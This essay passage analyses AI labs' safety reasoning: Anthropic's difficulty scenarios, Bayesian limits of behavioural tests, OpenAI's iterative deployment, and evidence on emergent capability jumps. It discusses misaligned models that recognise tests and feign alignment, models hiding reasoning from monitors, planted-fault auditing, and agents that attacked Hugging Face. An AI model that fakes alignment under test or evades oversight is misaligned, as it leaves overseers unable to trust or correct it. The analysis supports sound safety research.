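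Anthropic guessed that the computation used to train the largest models might grow a thousandfold over the next five years, compared with about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and *Core views* does not limit how many of them can occur between tests. Anthropic said only that it planned to make commitments tying further development to safety standards, which later took the form of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

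Anthropic studies dangerous failure modes partly to depend less on warning signs that appear gradually. Researchers train a trait such as deception into a model too weak to be dangerous. In the best case, they learn how the trait varies with scale and can predict when it will emerge suddenly in larger models. This lets them study the problem early, but they still have to assume that a fault produced deliberately in a small model resembles one that arises by itself in a large one.

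### Why a clean test reveals so little

A lab can learn which scenario it is in from a safety test only if the result would probably differ between scenarios. Anthropic warns that pessimistic scenarios can look optimistic, and it applies this warning to its own research. If its other work went well, it would expect to produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests, which it says could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic.

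Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. Write *S* for a scenario and *E* for a test result. The probability of the scenario after the test is

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*E* | *S*) · P(*S*) / P(*E*)

Suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely. In 2023, Olah wrote that his colleagues' views averaged out to something like this uniform prior, with little evidence to move them, though he declined to give an official distribution. Suppose also, for illustration, that a model passes a behavioural test with probability 0.9 in the optimistic scenario, 0.6 in the intermediate one and 0.8 in the pessimistic one. The pessimistic figure is high because a capable, misaligned model may recognise the test and behave well.

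The overall probability of a pass is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.77. A pass raises the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 33% to (0.8 × ⅓) / 0.77, or about 35%.

| Evidence | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One pass | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| One failure | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Five independent passes | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Ten independent passes | 75% | 1% | 23% |

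Passing a test is mostly evidence against the intermediate scenario, where faults are real but visible. Failing one makes the pessimistic scenario slightly less likely, because under these assumptions a misaligned model in that scenario would usually hide its faults. The lab might still need to treat the failure as urgent, because the fault could do harm.

Repeating the tests helps only slowly, and the table overstates how much it helps. A model that can recognise one test as a test can probably recognise similar ones, so ten passes are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Even if the tests were truly independent, the lab would need about 25 passes in a row to bring the probability of the pessimistic scenario down to 5%.

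### What would separate the scenarios better

A test is more useful if a misaligned model can't easily pass it just by behaving well. Anthropic's main candidate is interpretability, which might let researchers see deceptive reasoning inside a model even when its answers are faultless. Anthropic wrote that telling the best scenarios from the worst seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but "merely very difficult with interpretability".

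Suppose an internal inspection comes out clean with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 under the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. A single clean inspection then lowers the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 33% to 12.5%, and a second, independent one lowers it to under 4%. Inspection is a much better test than the behavioural one because a clean result is 4.5 times as likely in the optimistic scenario as in the pessimistic one, compared with only 1.125 times for the behavioural test.

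Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, has given a reason to hope that internal tests will keep this advantage. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is less clear that it will get better at not thinking about the test while it does so. However, researchers inspecting a model can only find what they know how to look for, and if their tools miss most deceptive reasoning, the figure of 0.2 should be much higher.

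Researchers can estimate that figure by having one team plant a hidden fault in some models through training, but not in others, and a second team try to tell which models have it. The second team's clean results mean very little if it passes eight out of ten faulty models and a good deal more if it passes only two, at least for faults like the planted ones.

Olah described two further ideas in his forum reply. First, models may attempt deception before they are good at it, so researchers might catch clumsy attempts in smaller models or earlier in training. Second, researchers could vary a factor other than the model's capability, such as how closely people supervise it. If weak supervision causes misalignment in a less capable model, researchers can study how supervision and capability interact, and perhaps safely observe behavior that would otherwise appear only in a dangerous system.

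Watching for clumsy attempts at deception works only if something like continuity holds. On the earlier scale of ten points per doubling, suppose a model starts trying to deceive its testers at a score of 60 and succeeds reliably at 80. A lab that tests at every doubling will see at least one model in between, but a lab that goes from a model at 55 to one at 95 will see none, whether because capability jumped or because the lab raised inputs sixteenfold without stopping to test.

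### The rule of assuming the worst

Anthropic writes that signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. It concludes that it should always act as if it may still be in one, unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not.

The word "may" matters here because if Anthropic acted as though the pessimistic scenario were true, it would have to stop building very advanced AI, which is what it thinks the scenario requires. It evidently means only that anyone who claims the danger is absent has to prove it. This is sensible when tests reveal little. But *Core views* does not say what evidence would be sufficient, or what the company must refrain from doing until it has that evidence. To make the rule testable, Anthropic would have to name the tests that count, estimate how often a misaligned model would pass them, and set a probability below which it could be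 less cautious.

Speaking for himself, Hubinger argued in the same spirit in 2025 that researchers had little evidence against the harder scenarios. Anthropic's binding rules seem to have moved the other way. In a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

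On that description, Anthropic could still believe it may be in a pessimistic scenario, but a lack of evidence to the contrary would no longer oblige it to stop on its own. The 2023 rule would then guide how Anthropic interprets evidence but have much less influence over what it builds.

### What Anthropic's staff have said since

Most later statements about difficulty come from individual employees. Olah has drawn a graph of possible difficulty levels, which include trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Roughly, engineers could solve a steam-engine problem by building and tinkering, an Apollo problem would need an enormous organised effort, and a P versus NP problem might remain unsolved for decades. The steam engine corresponds approximately to medium-easy and Apollo to medium-hard.

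Hubinger used this graph in November 2025 in a public version of a document he had written for colleagues. He considered current models pretty well aligned. If all that remained was to train away easily detected faults, he thought the problem would be at the trivial or steam-engine level and developers would cope. But he thought an Apollo-level problem was still very possible and didn't rule out something close to P versus NP.

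He argues that researchers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, so they have not yet had to oversee a system whose work they cannot follow. Models have pretended to be aligned, but they tend to write out their misaligned reasoning where people can read it. As in the Bayesian example, success on these easy versions is likely whether or not the harder versions are solvable, so it should not change anyone's opinion much.

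Hubinger also compared his current views with estimates he had made in early 2024 of three ways in which models might become catastrophically misaligned:

- Training on text alone might produce a misaligned model. He had put this at 5–10% and lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave like predictors of text without goals of their own.
- Further training might accidentally select a misaligned character from among those a model can imitate. He had put this at 10–15%. Developers have seen it happen, but so far only with characters that are bad at hiding.
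- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a model for acquiring resources and power. He had put this at 20–25% and still considered it the most worrying, because developers had done little training of this kind.

The only estimate he explicitly lowered was for the risk that had already had the most chance to appear. He thinks developers may eventually have to get a training process right without being able to check the result, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. They could practise on weaker models with planted faults, but they could not repeatedly test and correct the system that mattered. This could happen even if capability rose smoothly throughout.

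Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that he has never been so optimistic and that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Earlier in 2025, he had been nervous enough about deceptive and rule-breaking models to write an internal memo, which he now thinks has aged badly. His main evidence is automated auditing, where one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) was better still.

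Audit scores like these may be misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test. Leike gives a partial answer to this concern. His colleagues removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was both much less test-aware and much less misaligned. If the good scores had depended mainly on test awareness, they should have become worse. This result is therefore more informative than another good score, although it covers only the test awareness that Anthropic's tools could detect.

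Leike agrees with Hubinger that aligning superintelligence is still an unsolved problem. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what their models produce. His optimism comes largely from setting a nearer goal, an AI system as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He expects existing models to develop into this through many small improvements, in a transition that "looks pretty continuous", so that safeguards can improve along with them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher from outside Anthropic, who similarly thinks alignment is easier than expected because progress has been extremely smooth and developers can fail many times and learn from it.

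Hubinger thinks automating alignment research is a very good plan but doubts it is enough, because people may still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, they have to align the automated researcher itself, and a race may leave it too little time. A reader of Leike's post added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Leike accepts the point about time, writing that AI has begun to improve itself and that capabilities might soon rise much faster. His continuity claim is therefore about the size of each step, not how long each one will last.

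Amodei's views suggest that the later steps are more dangerous than the earlier ones. According to Transformer, he has written that problems seem especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, then expands radically. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A smooth rise in capability could still make a model more powerful than people, and much of the experience gained before that point might not apply afterwards.

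In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a follow-up post, he cited Anthropic's latest risk report and called the danger from present models low, according to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026). *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems improving themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

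Not everyone at the company seems to share his concern. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that conversations had suggested to him that much of Anthropic regards all the problems as prosaic and expects to muddle through by being better run than its rivals. If this outsider's impression is accurate, many of the staff are preparing for a medium-easy scenario, while Hubinger, by then the company's Alignment Science Lead, thinks it has no plan for the hardest part.

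## Tracing a change of assumption: OpenAI's move from sudden to gradual AGI

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, one of which will be the first AGI. An auditor can check such a claim by comparing the lab's documents from before and after the change, which should differ wherever the assumption mattered. OpenAI's older documents only partly fit its account.

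### GPT-2 and the releases of 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The language model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment.

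That version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI followed it with a version of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August, and finally the full model. Each was two to three times the size of the one before, and the full model was nearly thirteen times the size of the first. In RAND's terms, this was a shaping action, because OpenAI used its release schedule to keep the steps small.

OpenAI also learned from its partners' research as it released GPT-2 in stages. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that partners at Cornell University had shown people articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Software that detected machine-written text was right less than 96% of the time, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. The company planned to release the full model a few months later but said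 that partners' findings, or misuse of the August version, could change this. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gave "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one reason for going ahead.

### Gradual progress as an aim

OpenAI already held the gradual view of AGI in 2023, two years before it presented that view as its current one. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI must therefore have changed its mind by then, and in 2025 it mostly changed how it used the view.

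In 2023 OpenAI wanted a gradual transition to AGI so that people and institutions would have time to adapt. It also wanted to release weaker systems first, to avoid having only one chance to get things right. Even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. It also suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast they increased their training computation.

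A lab that has to make progress gradual needs a way to slow down. If progress is gradual on its own, the lab can continue development and learn as it goes, which is much closer to how OpenAI reasoned in 2025.

### The argument of 2025

OpenAI describes a discontinuous world as one where AI goes from solving toy problems to transforming society in one step. With no intermediate systems to learn from, a lab can only practice for that step by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

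Written out with its unstated premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes more useful through a series of systems, with no leap to AGI.
2. What a lab learns from the current system applies to the next one.
3. Public use reveals faults that the lab's own tests would miss.
4. Releasing the current system does less harm than those lessons prevent.
5. Deployment therefore makes AI safer overall.

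Only the first premise is about continuity. The conclusion depends most on the claim that lessons carry over, because a lab that learns a lot about one system gains little safety if the next behaves differently. Continuity makes lessons more likely to carry over, but two systems with similar capabilities can still differ in their training or goals.

OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It warns against assuming that present training methods produce aligned systems by default, and it is cautious about lessons from earlier models, including lessons from different training methods. Yet it immediately applies its argument to models that reason at length before answering, which it calls a new paradigm, and proposes to learn from real-world use how to make them safe. By its own warning, lessons from earlier chatbots are least reliable after this kind of change.

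A simple formula separates continuity from the other premises. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a system reveals a serious fault that the lab would otherwise have missed, and *q* the chance that the lesson applies to later systems. Let *H* be the harm that the lesson would then prevent, and *h* the expected harm from the release itself. The net benefit of deployment for safety is

*p* · *q* · *H* − *h*

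The values below are invented, and capability could be rising smoothly in every row.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *H* | *h* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of a fairly harmless model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | +14 |
| The same, but lessons seldom carry over | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | −4 |
| Public release of a more dangerous model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 40 | −16 |
| The dangerous model, for trusted users only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | +11 |

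Continuity alone therefore doesn't show that deployment helps, or that a public release is better than a restricted one. A lab may learn nearly as much from a restricted release, with much less risk. OpenAI itself expects that some future models may be too risky to release normally. It might restrict those models to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed without releasing the AI itself.

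The formula also makes deployment look too good, because *h* should include the effect of a release on everyone else. OpenAI says that people saw the launch of ChatGPT as either a setback or a learning opportunity, depending on whether they expected sudden or continuous progress. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replies that the launch mattered mainly because it was a "starting gun" for interest and spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. These effects could make AI more or less safe, but they have little to do with whether progress is continuous.

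### Did OpenAI rewrite the history of GPT-2?

OpenAI cites its decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of caution in a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who worked on that release, rejects this explanation. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he praised most of OpenAI's 2025 document but objected that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, so he considered the episode fully consistent with iterative deployment.

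The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The announcement, which he co-wrote, gives misuse as the reason for holding the model back and does not mention AGI arriving suddenly. The later releases also worked much as iterative deployment is supposed to.

His account slightly oversimplifies the beginning, however. In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance on withholding the full model. OpenAI may have planned to release GPT-2 in stages from the start, but it did not announce that plan at first.

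The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that its caution in 2019 was partly practice, on a weak model, for handling stronger ones. The company wrote at the time that safety concerns would probably grow and that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what they should publish. But a lab that expects gradual progress has just as much reason to practise early. The caution therefore shows that OpenAI expected more dangerous systems, but not whether it expected them to arrive suddenly. Some of its staff may well have believed in a sudden leap, even though the announcement didn't mention one.

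OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The wording of the passage seems to have varied. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model", while another version has "initially didn't release". The word "initially" brings the passage slightly closer to Brundage's account but does not address his main objection.

The history matters to Brundage because it affects later decisions. If OpenAI was cautious in 2019 because it wrongly expected sudden progress, anyone who accepts continuity can dismiss similar caution now, but continuity gives no reason to do so if OpenAI was cautious because nobody yet knew what people would do with the model. Brundage thought the passage put the burden of proof on those who want a lab to stop releasing models, requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Mowshowitz adds that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight.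 Critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, which it could not have undone. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI find out whether the fears were justified while it could still stop.

### What "continuous" means

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published another objection, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's. The response points out that forecasters normally call progress continuous when it follows the trend of past data. OpenAI seems to mean something closer to slow and gradual, since it treats continuity as a reason for optimism about trial and error. But OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to make it more different from today's world than today's world is from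 the 1500s. The response calls this combination doublespeak and adds that predicting chaos accurately does not make it any safer.

OpenAI could mean continuity relative to inputs, as Shah and colleagues do, which is compatible with centuries of change in a few years. That would make its position consistent but undermine much of its conclusion, because learning from each system takes calendar time. A lab that needs four months of public use to find and fix a serious fault can apply the lesson to its next model if it releases models twice a year, but if it releases one every month, it will have released three more before it finishes.

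OpenAI says that AI models have been growing steadily in "usefulness" over the years. This makes the assumption harder to test, because usefulness is different from capability and is measured here over calendar time. A model can become more useful because the company gives it better software to work with, and it can gain a dangerous ability that makes no difference to most customers. The document also does not specify how large a gain would count as a leap.

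Mowshowitz calls the assumption itself far too strong. He agrees that AI will not go straight from useless to self-improving, but he worries about what he calls phase changes, where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He has cited GPT models as examples elsewhere, and here he adds o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Deep Research, its tool for long online investigations. He expects the most important phase changes to come later, and thinks that a single new capability could make safeguards fail and, at the same time, make failure much more dangerous.

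This claim is easier to defend than a prediction of jumps, because it can be true even if AI improves as gradually as OpenAI expects. OpenAI's best answer is that it plans to test continuously and combine several safeguards, so that one failure need not be fatal. Mowshowitz doubts that the safeguards are independent, since the skills that get a model past one would help it past the others. He supported iterative deployment when he wrote this, but thinks it can work well only if the lab uses it partly to find out when to stop.

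Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems often and makes each one only slightly different from the last. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, because some of its systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before. How much they differ depends as much on OpenAI's choices as on how AI capabilities progress.

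Commercial interest is another reason to check the argument closely. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products in use suits OpenAI's business strategy. Mowshowitz thinks that the company deploys iteratively mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case agreed with the business case in 2025 more or less by coincidence. If so, OpenAI would not necessarily change its approach once the two conflicted.

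### Two futures in November 2025

Eight months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two schools of thought rather than a single continuous world. One holds that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, to which society will have time to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen.

OpenAI treated AI of roughly the capability available at the time as a normal technology, and wanted it to spread everywhere with few new rules. For superintelligence, it took the possibility of faster change seriously and thought that ordinary regulation might then achieve little. It also asked whether the field should slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with less and less human help. It wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent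 systems without being able to align and control them robustly. This is an exception to the March argument, because it requires safety before deployment where the stakes are highest.

The same document shows where OpenAI stopped trusting extrapolation. Within a few years, AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected tasks of days or weeks soon. But it admitted that it did not know how to think about systems that could do centuries of work, which the trend could reach without a sudden jump.

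OpenAI did not give up iterative deployment at this point. In January 2026, a member of its product policy staff was still explaining the reasons for it on an episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist was much more pessimistic in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that internal results lead him to strongly expect that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects systems in the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", and he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

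Pachocki's essay does not commit him to expecting a discontinuous world, although it uses the word "jumps." He is comparing the coming years with the three since mid-2023, when OpenAI first became confident that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He also says that, over several years, AI becomes more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers, and he regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

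Gains of that size could come quickly without any jump relative to inputs, as in the earlier table of doublings. Pachocki gives no figures for inputs that would show whether he expects fast but continuous progress or a true discontinuity.

The pace of research matters here because research effort is one of the inputs. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). An agent's workday may be worth more or less than a researcher's, so this figure cannot simply be added to the human effort. But it suggests that counting OpenAI's staff had become a poor way to measure its research.

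Pachocki's other remarks weaken the 2025 argument more. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. Such surprises make a lab's forecasts less reliable for preparing for its next model. He adds that current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a system is. A lab could then see smooth progress in mathematics and programming while knowing much less about a model's judgement or its ability to manipulate people.

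He also questions whether what models learn in training carries over to new situations. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how this happens, and he thinks it is unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He cites the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the values OpenAI had taught them in different settings. Without a theory, OpenAI has to watch how its models behave, mainly by reading their written reasoning, and this method is becoming less dependable.

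Pachocki still expects a series of systems that improve with their inputs, and he still favours iteration, building up safety cases step by step for more capable AI. But he is no longer optimistic about pace, and he no longer assumes that the lessons will arrive in time and apply to the next system, a premise the 2025 conclusion depended on. He has also changed the purpose of deployment. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to release models to learn from their use. Pachocki wants deployment to focus mainly on defence, such as securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents, and the learning he describes takes place mostly inside the lab, with an automated researcher working on alignment.

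It is less clear how far the company has moved with him. Pachocki signed the essay alone and often writes in the first person. He says that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary, but also that it directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), concludes that OpenAI's default plan is still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who says that the attitude in the essay had been common inside the company all along but had not come through in its public statements. If the employee is right, some of the apparent change between March 2025 and September 2026 was in what the company was willing to publish, rather than in what its researchers believed.

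## Testing whether capability rises smoothly

The iterative approach needs each new system to be only moderately more capable than the last one the lab tested. Shah and colleagues support this with four claims:

1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that attract a lot of effort.
2. General AI capability has not jumped so far.
3. Single tasks sometimes jump, but dramatic cases are rare and may come from the way researchers score the task.
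4. Specific arguments for a future jump seem weak.

They call the evidence "relatively robust" on balance, but nearly all of it predates 2025.

### Jumps in other technologies

When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they split it into many smaller problems, which Shah and colleagues argue makes overall progress smoother. If the technology needs all the solutions together, the unsolved problems still limit progress after a breakthrough on one of them. If one solution can replace another, surprises tend to average out.

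How much averaging smooths progress depends on how independent the lines of research are. Suppose overall capability is the average of 25 lines, and each varies from one model to the next with a standard deviation of ten points. If the lines are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only two points, since 10/√25 = 2. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is about seven. Shah and colleagues expect such lines to be at least partly independent, but a better training method could well improve programming, mathematics and planning together.

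To find out how often jumps happen, they use a historical search by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress arrived. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and an invention adds 200 units in five years, a hundred years of progress has arrived in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

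*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many were in trends too patchy to extrapolate. Only 14 were both larger than a hundred years and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.

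About 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps of this kind. If that rate applied to record-setting AI models, ten in a row would have a 13% chance of including at least one such jump (1 − 0.986¹⁰). The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump.

But the ten-year cut-off is too high for a safety plan. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-5 in 2025, so a lab that went straight from one to the other would have been about five years early, and AI Impacts would not have counted the jump. The group found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. For AlexNet, it had only two earlier years of contest results to compare with. These findings rule out enormous jumps in AI's past but provide little evidence about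 jumps of two or three years.

AI Impacts also measured progress over time, whereas the continuity assumption concerns progress relative to inputs. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. They followed the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Part of the jump therefore came from greater inputs, though physicists had also found a new source of energy.

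Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend line chosen. The tonnage of British warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none if one expects a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards a fixed date. Changing the trend line also reduces the lead of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13. If AI research starts to accelerate itself, two forecasters could disagree in the same way about whether a new model was a jump.

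### A general factor that rises with computation

Shah and colleagues cite two studies that give more direct evidence, from AI itself. Owen (2024) tried to predict scores on broad collections of tasks from training computation. His predictions for models with ten times more computation were off by up to 20 percentage points. That is fairly predictable by the standards of the field, but a lab that forecast 50% might get 70%. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computation.

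Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. They tested whether a few combined scores could account for most of the differences between models on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and programming. One combined score, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences in scores between models, and three together accounted for about 97%.

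Within a family, this general score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In simplified notation, for a model *m* in family *f*,

*S*ₘ ≈ *θ*_f · log(*C*ₘ) + *ν*_f

where *S* is capability, *C* is computation, and *θ* and *ν* describe how efficiently the family turns computation into capability. A second equation converts *S* into success on a harder task by way of an S-shaped curve. With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also published their fitted curves in advance so that anyone could check them against later models.

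This is good evidence for continuity within a family but much weaker evidence for continuity between families, because *θ* and *ν* can change whenever a lab adopts a new design, and the equations don't limit how much. The small Llama 2 models help predict the large one, but not the first model of a family built differently. Shah and colleagues expect a radically new training technique to follow its own scaling law, but they think a leap is unlikely, mainly because of the historical base rate.

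The general factor is also in tension with another part of their argument. They tolerate narrow surprises because a model's other abilities should hold it back, but if one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, abilities usually rise together. Abilities can rise together over the years while surprises remain local, so this doesn't refute them. But a new model family that was much more efficient would look like the broad jump that the plan cannot handle.

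### Jumps on single tasks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares sudden gains on single tasks to daily temperatures, which vary far more than seasonal averages. Its best-known example is three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model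 of the same general type, with roughly eight times as much computation, and it passed the test without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

The gaps between these models are large, however. Going from 8% to 80% at addition took about thirteen times as much computation, or nearly four doublings. A lab that built and tested a model at every doubling would have had three more results in between, and the rise might have looked steep instead of sudden. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for tasks where models went from guessing to above 90% in one step of scaling and found only a few. They describe two, a set of mathematical word problems and a task that researchers picked for its odd behaviour, and in both the step was about a tenfold increase in computation or more. Most reported jumps were below 50 percentage points.

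Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), go further and argue that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has *L* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a researcher gives credit only when every step is right, the model's score is

success = *p*ᴸ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the paper applies this formula to tokens. It works equally well for the steps of a longer task. Here is what happens over 50 steps:

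| Accuracy per step | Average errors in 50 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points, and the model goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not. Small test sets make the change look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 attempts, so the lab would probably record its success rate as zero.

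Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden improvement became gradual. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

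### How much a smoother score settles

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where there are no intermediate steps to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. When they scored Google's LaMDA models by the probability each assigned to the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

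*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also used continuous scoring but still found sharp changes. It plots performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two large sets of exam questions, performance began to improve once loss fell to a certain level, under both the ordinary scoring method and two continuous ones. The result is less alarming because a lab can track loss and forecast it well, but the lab would have to know beforehand the level of loss at which each dangerous ability begins to improve.

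*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments that trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed that sets their starting point. On tasks such as adding longer numbers than those in training, some models learned the skill and others did not, and the results formed two clusters even under a continuous score. If frontier training behaves this way, a lab can at best forecast the probability that its next model will have an ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, also in small models. Nobody has shown that either result holds for frontier models.

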